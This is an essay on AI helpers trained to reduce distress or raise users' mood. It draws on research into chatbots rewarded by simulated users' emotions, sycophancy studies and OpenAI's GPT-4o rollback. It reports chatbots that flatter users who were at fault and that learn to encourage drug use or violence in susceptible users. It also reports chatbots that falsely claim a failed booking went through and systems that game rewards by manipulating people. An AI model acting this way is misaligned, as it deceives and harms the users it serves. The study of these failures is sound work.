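A hedonist can accept all of this and still defend minimizing distress. Minimizing the ten-week score led to the wrong choice, shelter, at n = 2 because the score left out later distress. Over the whole period, challenge produces less total distress than shelter. On this view, a helper should still minimize distress but measure it over a longer period.

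This is a good reply, and it covers most of the medical and psychological cases. With both phobias and chronic pain, the advantage of quick relief disappears when we look at distress over a year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mention that YouTube also explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later reduces viewers' trust in the recommendations.

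But a longer horizon can also make things worse, because it gives the program time to change the person whose reactions supply its reward. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a program can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one gives the program a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one gives +100. The program gains nothing by converting Bob if it plans over one or two steps, but converting him is its best option over three or more. A shorter horizon would therefore protect Bob, but it would also bring back the clickbait.

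The helper in the model could do something similar. Suppose that ten weeks of persuading the person that failure doesn't matter cause distress of 0.5 a week, and that each later demand then causes only 0.5. The total is 5 + 0.5n, which is lower than under matched challenge for every n, and lower than under shelter if even one demand is coming. The total is the same whether the demands are exams that the person was taking too seriously, in which case this may be excellent help, or warnings from a doctor, in which case it is dangerous. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence on Bob look welcome.

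In a closer case they describe, a woman named Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she asked for help.

A designer could choose which version of Alice to obey, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. Judging each moment by how the person feels at that moment rewards the conversion of Bob, and judging everything by the person's final view rewards it even more. Judging by the person's initial view locks in what they wanted at the start, so a therapy chatbot would go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user, Charlie, once endorsed. A stricter rule permits only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having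 no AI at all, which often leaves doing nothing as the only option. These small constructed examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that a system's record of satisfying what people say they want can't show whether it respected their choices or shaped them.

An unlimited horizon also doesn't make up for a mistaken target, such as one that values hardship too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0. Now and then it reaches a stepping stone worth −1, and from there it can move on to a goal with a large reward, say 100, before returning to the ordinary state for about a hundred steps. Moving on yields an average of about 1 per step in the long run. Suppose the designer,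 knowing that the stepping stone is useful, adds a small reward of 5 for being there. The agent can then collect 5 at every step by never leaving, so it stays, and the real result is −1 per step forever, the worst possible. Similarly, a coach who is paid according to how hard an athlete trains has a reason never to let her compete.

### Grief, truth and chosen hardship

Some cases don't seem to depend on the time horizon. A pill that permanently ended a widower's grief the day after the funeral, with no side effects and no effect on his later relationships, would lower his lifetime total of distress. Many people would still refuse it, because being sad seems to them part of having loved the person who died. A hedonist can answer that real pills would have side effects, and that people who object to this one are tacitly assuming it has some too. That may explain part of their reaction. An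 objective-list theorist can say instead that grief is a correct response to a loss, and that responding correctly is worth something. On either view, a widower who can't get out of bed three years later needs help with the grief itself.

Unwelcome truth is a harder case for the hedonist, because the person can have little time left in which to suffer from being deceived. A woman with three months to live asks her doctor what the scan showed. A convincing lie might give her the least distress for the rest of her life, and she would never find out. She may want to know anyway, so that she can see her brother and decide who gets the house. A desire theorist can explain directly why the lie wrongs her. A hedonist has to appeal to the effects of doctors lying in general, since patients who know that doctors lie will stop believing good news. That is a sound reason for doctors to be honest, but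 it explains the harm to other patients, not to her.

People also choose hardship for its own sake. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and he will hate it if he becomes one. If we count only distress, he shouldn't become a poet, but many people will find that conclusion too quick. Counting desires doesn't settle the question, because what he wants now conflicts with what he will want later. He might be better off if a friend talked him out of it. It is less plausible that climbing is always a mistake for a mountaineer who comes home cold, frightened and proud.

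Another answer to many such cases is the classical hedonist's view that pleasure counts as well as pain. The mountaineer's pride may outweigh the fear, and the dying woman's pleasure in an evening with her brother may outweigh her distress at the bad news. But a helper who weighs pleasure against distress in this way is no longer minimizing distress.

### When the lowest possible score is death

Another policy in the model is to sedate the person deeply and permanently, or to kill them painlessly, which makes total distress 0 for every n. This policy scores better than all the others, and its advantage grows with a longer horizon because there is more future distress to prevent. A toy example from Cross and colleagues has the same structure. A railway controller's values match its owners' for three of the four ways to set a pair of switches, but it rates the fourth, a crash, above the rest.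 Similarly, a distress score can be right about nearly every state a living person is in and still rate ending their life as the best outcome.

Philosophers know this problem as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. Karl Popper proposed replacing the pursuit of the greatest happiness with a demand for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to use it. Smart added that, on this view, a painless murder would benefit its victim, and even a slightly painful one would usually spare him more suffering from toothache and illness than the murder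 itself caused.

Popper also held that people should resist tyranny and tolerate the tolerant, and either principle might stop the ruler. Smart doubted that these principles could outweigh the duty to reduce suffering if someone took that duty seriously.

Negative utilitarians have several replies to the objection. Knutsson (2019) argues that it is at least as damaging to traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. Under that theory, someone should kill everybody in a paradise if slightly happier beings would replace them. Knutsson finds this worse than killing to prevent something terrible, because people sometimes accept the latter, as when a vet puts down an injured animal. The comparison of the two theories is persuasive, but it doesn't defend negative utilitarianism against people who reject both, and Knutsson doesn't claim that it does.

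Knutsson also denies that the dead lose anything good, because no experience is better than neutral. On this view, what people call pleasure is relief or the absence of trouble. Most people would say that enjoying a meal or a joke can be better than neutral. Knutsson replies that the disagreement may be over how to label such experiences, and concedes that further argument may not do much to resolve it.

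Other replies concern what would happen in practice. An attempt to end all suffering by force might fail and leave more of it, and people who try to reduce suffering need the cooperation of others who want to live. Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, adds that someone who thinks only bad things count can still recognize duties not to kill, or treat a premature death and a ruined life's project as bad in themselves. Ajantaival is answering critics such as Toby Ord, who argued that negative utilitarianism would favor the healthcare system that saves the fewest lives. These replies defend a sensible person who cares most about suffering, but they don't defend a score of one patient's distress, because it leaves out the duties, the badness of early death, and the effects on other people that the practical replies depend on.

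Milder views avoid the problem more easily. Knutsson and Vinding use the term strong negative utilitarianism only for impartial views concerned solely with minimizing suffering or ill-being. They also describe views that give suffering special weight but leave some role for happiness. In *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, accepted that relieving misery is often more urgent than promoting happiness, but as a rule of thumb for public policy and not as the foundation of ethics.

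Once the model includes happiness, its results depend heavily on how much weight happiness gets. Suppose two later demands are coming, each lasting a week, and every week awake brings 1.5 units of enjoyment. Over 12 weeks, enjoyment minus distress is 18 − 12.3 = 5.7 with matched challenge, 2 with shelter and 0 with permanent sedation. If a week's enjoyment is worth only 1 unit, the totals fall to −0.3 for challenge and −4 for shelter, so sedation scores highest. That may be the right answer for someone who is dying in pain that nothing else relieves. For nearly everyone else, it would mean that the helper had undervalued an ordinary week.

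## Chatbots trained on a simulated user's emotion score

In the model with demands and capacity, the helper could decide how hard each week would be. A chatbot can't do that, but it writes its own replies, and developers can reward it for how those replies make the user feel. In July 2025, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent published a way to do this without human users.

In *RLVER* ("reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards"), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, a program that writes text, by having it talk to a second one that played a person with a problem. The second model kept a running score of how its character felt, and the researchers used that score as the reward signal.

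### One conversation, step by step

Before a conversation starts, the simulator receives a character's age, job, habits and way of speaking, and a detailed account of what has gone wrong in the character's life. It also receives an intention that it must not reveal outright. For example, the character may want practical advice, or may want to hear that a quarrel was somebody else's fault. The chatbot sees none of this. Its instructions describe it as good at making a friend feel better and give it the goal of improving the friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer.

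Each turn then has four steps:

1. The simulated user describes part of the problem.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. The simulator works out what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the character would feel about it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction.
4. The simulator writes the character's next message in a mood that matches the new score.

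At a score of 100, the character can say thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the character leaves. Otherwise the conversation stops after a fixed number of turns. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100, so the chatbot receives 0.72 if the character ends at 72.

The emotion score is close to the inverse of a distress score, since a chatbot that raises the character's mood also lowers their distress. But the simulator's instructions define the score partly by how much the character enjoys and takes part in the conversation. A chatbot can therefore raise the score by being enjoyable to talk to, even if the character's problem troubles them as much as before.

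The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on 500 of these scenarios. They tested it on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulated user in new scenarios. The best version raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76 per cent to 9 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model and the best on the benchmark at the time, scored 82.4. The trained chatbot lost very little elsewhere, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

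### What the higher score measures

The training and the benchmark used the same score, and by default the same language model played the users in both. The jump to 79.2 therefore shows mainly that training raised the score it rewarded, on problems the chatbot had not seen before. It is weak evidence that a person would be better off.

The trained chatbots showed some signs of real skill. Another language model graded them on five abilities, including empathy and the quality of their suggestions, and they beat the original on all five. Praise and deeper kinds of empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Early in training, a piece of advice typically lowered the character's emotion score by about four points, but by the end of the best run it raised the score, apparently because the chatbot had learned when advice is welcome.

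However, the experiment does not measure anyone's welfare, because the simulated user has no life after the last message. If a character decides to stop speaking to her sister, the experiment cannot show whether she later regrets it. The emotion score covers only a few minutes, whereas the invented helper's bonus covered ten weeks. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the simulator's scores correlate with an established questionnaire about the quality of a relationship. This supports reading the score as a measure of how understood someone feels, which is valuable but only part of how their life goes.

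The team also trained chatbots on more demanding characters, who revealed less about themselves and responded well only to replies that met their hidden needs. The ordinary characters would often cheer up at general encouragement. Training on the demanding characters worked less well, even when the chatbots were tested with those characters. In that test, the chatbot trained on them scored 44.7, and the one trained on the ordinary characters scored 59.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a chatbot too little feedback to learn from early in training. If so, developers who want a high score have a practical reason to train on simulated users who are easy to please.

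### An emotion reward for a booking assistant

A second design gives the reward after every reply. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, built an assistant for jobs such as finding and booking a hotel. At each turn it drafts several alternative replies. A simulated user reacts to each one, and the reaction counts as +1 if it is positive, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative. The reward, which the team calls the emotion advantage, is

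(this reply's reaction − average reaction) / standard deviation of the reactions

Suppose three of four replies annoy the user (−1) and the fourth leaves the user indifferent (0). The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth reply gets a normalized score of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. Training then pushes the assistant strongly towards the least annoying reply, even though none of the replies pleased the user.

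Researchers can more easily check whether a booking assistant did its job than whether an emotional support chatbot did. When Feng and colleagues trained a booking assistant on emotion alone, the simulated users' average sentiment rose from 0.34 to 0.40, but the share of conversations in which they got what they had asked for fell from 54.7 to 49.0 per cent. The assistant also left out or made up more details. On a second language model, the same training slightly raised the success rate, from 47.5 to 49.8 per cent, although errors of detail rose there too. So rewarding emotion alone doesn't always reduce task success, but it isn't a reliable way to improve it. Adding a reward for task success gave the highest success rate on both models. In a small test with paid volunteers, the assistant trained on both rewards scored a little higher than a version without emotion training, both for success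 and for how people felt afterwards.

When someone comes to a chatbot after a quarrel, researchers have no concrete result, such as a booking, to check. The nearest substitute is to check whether the chatbot is right about who was at fault.

### Users who privately want validation

Wang and colleagues gave each of their 500 characters one of eight hidden intentions. Sixty-six wanted the chatbot to agree that they were not at fault, and 57 wanted sincere praise for what they had done. Together these make up 24.6 per cent, the same share of RLVER's users that *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports as privately wanting validation. Most of the others wanted something else, such as advice, a good listener or help reflecting on their own part in the trouble.

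A chatbot could please the validation-seekers by working out who they are, telling them they are in the right and staying candid with everyone else, or by becoming more willing to take everyone's side. To find out which happens, Zhang and colleagues trained copies of the same small model in RLVER's environment and varied only the share of validation-seekers among the users, which was 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 per cent. Because identical training runs can differ by chance, they ran the training three times at each share except 12 per cent, which they ran once.

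They then gave each chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half of these posts. They measured how often each chatbot endorsed the poster, meaning that it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. A kind reply that mentioned something the poster had done wrong did not count as endorsement. Two language models from different developers labelled every reply, with the chatbot's identity hidden. Where two human annotators agreed on a label, each model gave the same label at least 96 per cent of the time.

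The original model endorsed about 34 in 100 posters who were at fault. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix, that figure rose by 3.1 points according to one labeller and 4.4 according to the other. At the lower rate, the figure would be about 42 in 100 with RLVER's own mix and about 50 with a mix that was half validation-seekers.

Some posts came with an added request to be told directly if the poster was in the wrong, but this did little to prevent the trained models from endorsing at-fault posters. In the runs with 24.6 or 50 per cent validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 percentage points for at-fault posters who had asked for honesty and 13 for those who had not, a difference small enough to be chance. The request had barely affected the original model either, so training did not cause its weak effect.

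It may seem odd that a quarter of the users can change how the chatbot treats the rest. The reason is that the reward counts the size of each reaction as well as the number of people who have it. Suppose that taking a validation-seeker's side raises their final score by 50 points, and that taking anyone else's side lowers theirs by 10. If a share s of users seek validation, taking everyone's side changes the average score by

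50s − 10(1 − s) = 60s − 10

which is positive whenever s is above one-sixth. At 24.6 per cent, the chatbot gains almost 5 points a conversation by agreeing with everybody, although three users in four would rather it didn't. The 50 and the 10 are invented, and the real chatbots changed gradually instead of flipping at one particular share, as one might expect if the gain from agreeing varies from conversation to conversation.

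The training records fit this account. Users' opening messages revealed little about their hidden intentions, so the chatbot could hardly tell the two groups apart. It also seldom tried challenging users, so those who would have welcomed a challenge rarely got the chance to reward one. During training, its endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71 to 92 per cent.

### Worse judgement or a lower bar?

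A chatbot that endorses more people who are at fault may have lost the ability to tell who is at fault, or it may tell as well as before but require less evidence before endorsing someone. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. It distinguishes discrimination, which here is how well the chatbot tells people who are at fault from people who aren't, from the criterion, which is how much evidence it requires before endorsing someone.

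In a hypothetical example, a chatbot rates how innocent each of ten posters seems, from 0 to 10. The five at fault get 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and the other five get 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The chatbot endorses anyone whose rating reaches a set threshold.

| Bar for endorsement | At-fault posters endorsed | Other posters endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The ratings are the same in both rows, so discrimination has not changed and only the criterion has moved. If the chatbot had lost its discrimination instead, the ratings would be jumbled, and it would endorse the two groups at more similar rates.

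With real data, researchers work backwards from the two rates. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the chatbot endorses and F the share of at-fault posters, and let z turn each share into a position on a bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The original model had H = 0.61 and F = 0.34, which gives d′ ≈ 0.69 and c ≈ 0.07. According to one labeller, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 per cent lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12. Applied to the original model, those changes would bring H to about 0.79 and F to about 0.50. According to the other labeller, c fell by more and d′ did not clearly change.

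So people heard more often that they had done nothing wrong, whether or not that was true. For those who weren't at fault, the reassurance was deserved, and it is good for someone lying awake over an imagined offence. But half of the people who were at fault would now hear that they weren't. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what they do next, which these single replies can't show. Reddit's verdicts are also only the opinions of strangers who have heard one side, so a few of the "wrong" endorsements may have been right.

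### The emotion score is not the only cause

Two of Zhang and colleagues' results count against the idea that rewarding a chatbot for users' feelings makes it sycophantic.

When none of the simulated users sought validation, the share of at-fault posters that the main model endorsed stayed at 34 to 36% during training. The reward was still based on the users' simulated emotions, but these users wanted things other than validation. Training on an emotion score can therefore leave a model's honesty unchanged if the simulated users don't prefer flattery.

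The team also replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the whole conversation. A language model gave the rating without seeing the emotion score or the user's hidden intention, and its instructions did not mention agreement. The effect was nearly as large. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 per cent raised endorsement by 0.13 with the rating and by 0.17 with the emotion score. Users' mood may still explain both results, because the rater could read their messages, and users who have just been told they were right write cheerful ones. The two rewards had a correlation of 0.76, so a developer who replaces a mood score with a satisfaction score may be rewarding much the same thing.

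The experiment tested the full set of shares of validation-seekers on only one small model, with one family of simulators playing all the users. A second model, Llama 3.1, endorsed more at-fault posters after training with 50 per cent validation-seekers, but in one of its runs without any, endorsement rose a little too. Results also varied between identical runs. At RLVER's own mix, endorsement of posters who asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one run and 6 in another. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human users.

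Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released chatbots that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six they could use endorsed more at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their starting models did. For one chatbot, the share endorsed rose from 30 to 64 per cent, while for the main version of RLVER's chatbot it rose by only 3 to 6 points. The researchers had predicted in writing that two particular chatbots would show the effect, but only one clearly did. These chatbots also differ from their starting models in many ways besides the mix of users, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled runs.

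Developers who relied on standard tests would not have noticed any of this. On a common sycophancy test, the trained versions of the main model stayed within about 4 points of the original. On a test of emotional intelligence, the original scored 50 and the trained versions scored between 48 and 58, with no pattern that matched their training. A third test measures "validation", but it counts a warm reply as validating even when the reply also names the poster's fault, so it mostly measures warmth. A test has to separate the posters who are at fault from the others to catch the change.

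### When the chatbot can tell who is susceptible

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, this time giving the chatbot each user's goal in words. It endorsed at-fault posters who had not said they wanted validation less often than the original model had, and most users were better off. But it endorsed at least 96 per cent of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault.

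Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same behavior in more alarming conditions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users talked to it as they would to a therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The chatbot had already had safety training and gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users to act on these temptations and explaining how.

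The team then made most users sensible and a few susceptible. The background information for susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from such cues and encourage them, while it treated the other 98 per cent properly. A random sample of 50 conversations would contain, on average, one bad one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change.

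In another setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea anyway. This spares the user some frustration in the short run, but a traveller who was told the booking went through finds out at the airport that it didn't.

Williams and colleagues built these users to reward bad behavior. They don't claim that real people are like this on average, only that a few probably are and that a few are enough to cause the problem. Their results are consistent with Zhang's if the chatbot's behavior depends on how much it knows about the user. A chatbot that can recognize the people who reward flattery would flatter them, while one that can't would move a little towards flattering everyone. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations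 with someone has much more information than one opening message provides, so it may be closer to Williams's case.

### Warmth without an emotion reward

A chatbot can become more agreeable even if it isn't rewarded for anyone's mood. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models to imitate the warmer replies, then asked the models questions with definite answers, including some about medicine and conspiracy theories.

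The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users also said they felt sad, which is when an honest answer may be hardest to give and matters most. It was 11 points when users included a false belief in the question, such as that London is the capital of France. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that one small model did worse on one of them.

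To check whether the training itself was to blame, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions did about as well as the original models or better. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported in an earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, that instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

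The result is a little less surprising given how the team defined warmth. Along with empathy and informal language, the rewriting added validating language, and validating what someone says is close to agreeing with it. A model that learns to open with "that makes total sense" has partly agreed before it gets to the facts. The experiment shows that this kind of warmth came with more errors, but not that a kind reply has to be less accurate.

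Evidence from current models suggests that sycophancy and acknowledging a user's feelings usually occur together but can be separated. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight recent models over several messages, and scored sycophancy separately from failure to acknowledge the user's feelings. The models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of the scenarios designed to test for it. These scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. Seven of the eight models rarely ignored feelings. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic and ignored feelings most often.

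When the team instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64 to 7 per cent, but its rate of failing to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27 to 3 per cent, and it also became colder, though less so. An instruction to be both honest and warm prevented most of this loss of warmth in the four models tested with it, although the team had tuned its wording to their own scoring rules.

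### How preference training can amplify sycophancy

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than with RLVER's simulated users. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Developers train a second program to predict those choices, then train the chatbot on that program's scores. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people making these comparisons often choose a well-written reply that agrees with the user over a correct one.

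Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how this preference ends up in the chatbot. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarizes the mechanism: if replies that endorse the user's view already tend to earn higher rewards, training strengthens the link. A standard formula for this kind of training shows how strong the effect can be. For two possible replies, it gives

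new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

where β sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its original behavior. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30 times in 100 and corrects them the other 70, and that agreeing earns 0.2 more reward. If β is 0.2, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the model now agrees 54 times in 100. If β is 0.1, which lets training push harder, it agrees 76 times in 100. The numbers are invented, but they show that raters needn't care much about agreement for it to become the usual reply.

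By the same formula, the first model would end up agreeing only 14 times in 100 if correcting the user earned 0.2 more reward than agreeing. Preference training amplifies whichever habit the rewards favor, so whether it increases sycophancy depends on the raters and the data. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two replies can't show whether the rater liked the accuracy or the agreement. That seems too strong, since developers can also ask for comparisons in which the agreeable reply is plainly wrong.

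It is also hard to reconcile with measurements of real models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three families of models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Before preference training, the models learn to predict ordinary text and then to imitate example answers. By the end of the second stage, they already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

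These were small models, and larger ones may develop differently. The example answers may also have introduced some sycophancy, because developers often get them from larger commercial chatbots that have had preference training themselves. Still, the result fits Zhang's, in which the original model, before any training with simulated users, already endorsed a third of the people who were at fault. A developer who removed every emotion score and thumbs-up from training would still need to correct those endorsements.

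## What comforting and agreeable chatbots do to the people who use them

When a chatbot falsely tells people that they did nothing wrong, the harm depends on whether they believe it and what they do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements about lying, breaking the law and other harmful acts, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time. In reply to ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed people's actions 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so far more often.

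Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate for those Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Developers have since replaced many of these models, but the newer ones Pulipaka and colleagues tested also gave in to users fairly often in difficult scenarios.

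### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third experiment, participants described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the team had made either agreeable or critical.

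| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

*Average rating after agreeable replies minus average rating after critical ones.*

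The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them, but half a point on a seven-point scale is still a noticeable change after one short conversation. Among participants who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

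A warm reply had about the same effect on both ratings as a machine-like one with the same content. The endorsement changed the ratings, which suggests that a chatbot can be kind without having this effect. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and were about 13 per cent more inclined to come back for more advice. They often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair". A developer who chose between the two chatbots by users' ratings would therefore release the one that made people less willing to apologize.

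None of this measures lasting welfare. Participants gave their ratings right after the exchange, and nobody asked them a month later whether they had apologized or the friendship had survived. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real quarrels either, and someone who stops apologizing to a bully may be better off.

The comparison also included only agreement and criticism, with no neutral reply, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, in a test with 1,099 people. A single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but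 this result suggests that agreement alone has less effect than it appears to have in the table. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as quiet agreement, so a comparison with a neutral chatbot may understate the effect.

How often users encounter this kind of agreement depends on what they ask about. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

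### An update that test users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favor agreement. OpenAI believes that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says that several changes may have combined to cause the problem.

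Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of model behavior, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some experienced staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

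OpenAI lists fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions among the update's faults, so the update did not simply make people calmer. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, and someone furious with their sister may like a reply that makes them angrier. The failure therefore came from rewarding momentary approval, which overlaps with lowering distress but is not the same. The episode is also weak evidence of harm, because OpenAI gave no figures on what happened to the people who followed the chatbot's advice.

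### Students who got no correction

Agreement can also hold back someone who is trying to solve a problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two programs that learn to make predictions from data, each with four planted mistakes. The students wrote down their first guesses about the mistakes, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes on each program. One of the two chatbots had instructions to go along with a student's mistaken ideas, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

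Students achieved on average 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot, but only 5 per cent with the agreeable one, a gain that chance could easily explain. They asked both chatbots a similar number of misguided questions. The agreeable chatbot confirmed the mistake, and the student then spent the session trying to make an irrelevant fix work. One student who did this said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot." The correcting chatbot also made students less confident in their wrong ideas, while the agreeable one left their confidence about the same.

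The students rated the two chatbots about equally enjoyable, helpful and reliable, and felt more engaged with the one that corrected them. Only 7 of the 24 noticed a difference in agreeableness. Some students blamed themselves for asking bad questions. Enjoyment ratings alone would have given a teacher no reason to choose the better chatbot.

Learning depends on finding out that a guess was wrong, much as the woman who feared supermarkets had to find out that she would not collapse. But correction does not always work. When the chatbot told one student plainly that a theory was wrong, the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. The difference between the two chatbots was also larger than students would meet in ordinary use, because the team built one to agree and gave both some information from the solutions. The team tested students on the same day, so the results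 can't show how much they would have learned over a term.

### Chatbots built for treatment

A chatbot that lowers distress can also do a lot of good. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial in which 106 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or an eating disorder used Therabot, a smartphone chatbot. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than being on a waiting list did.

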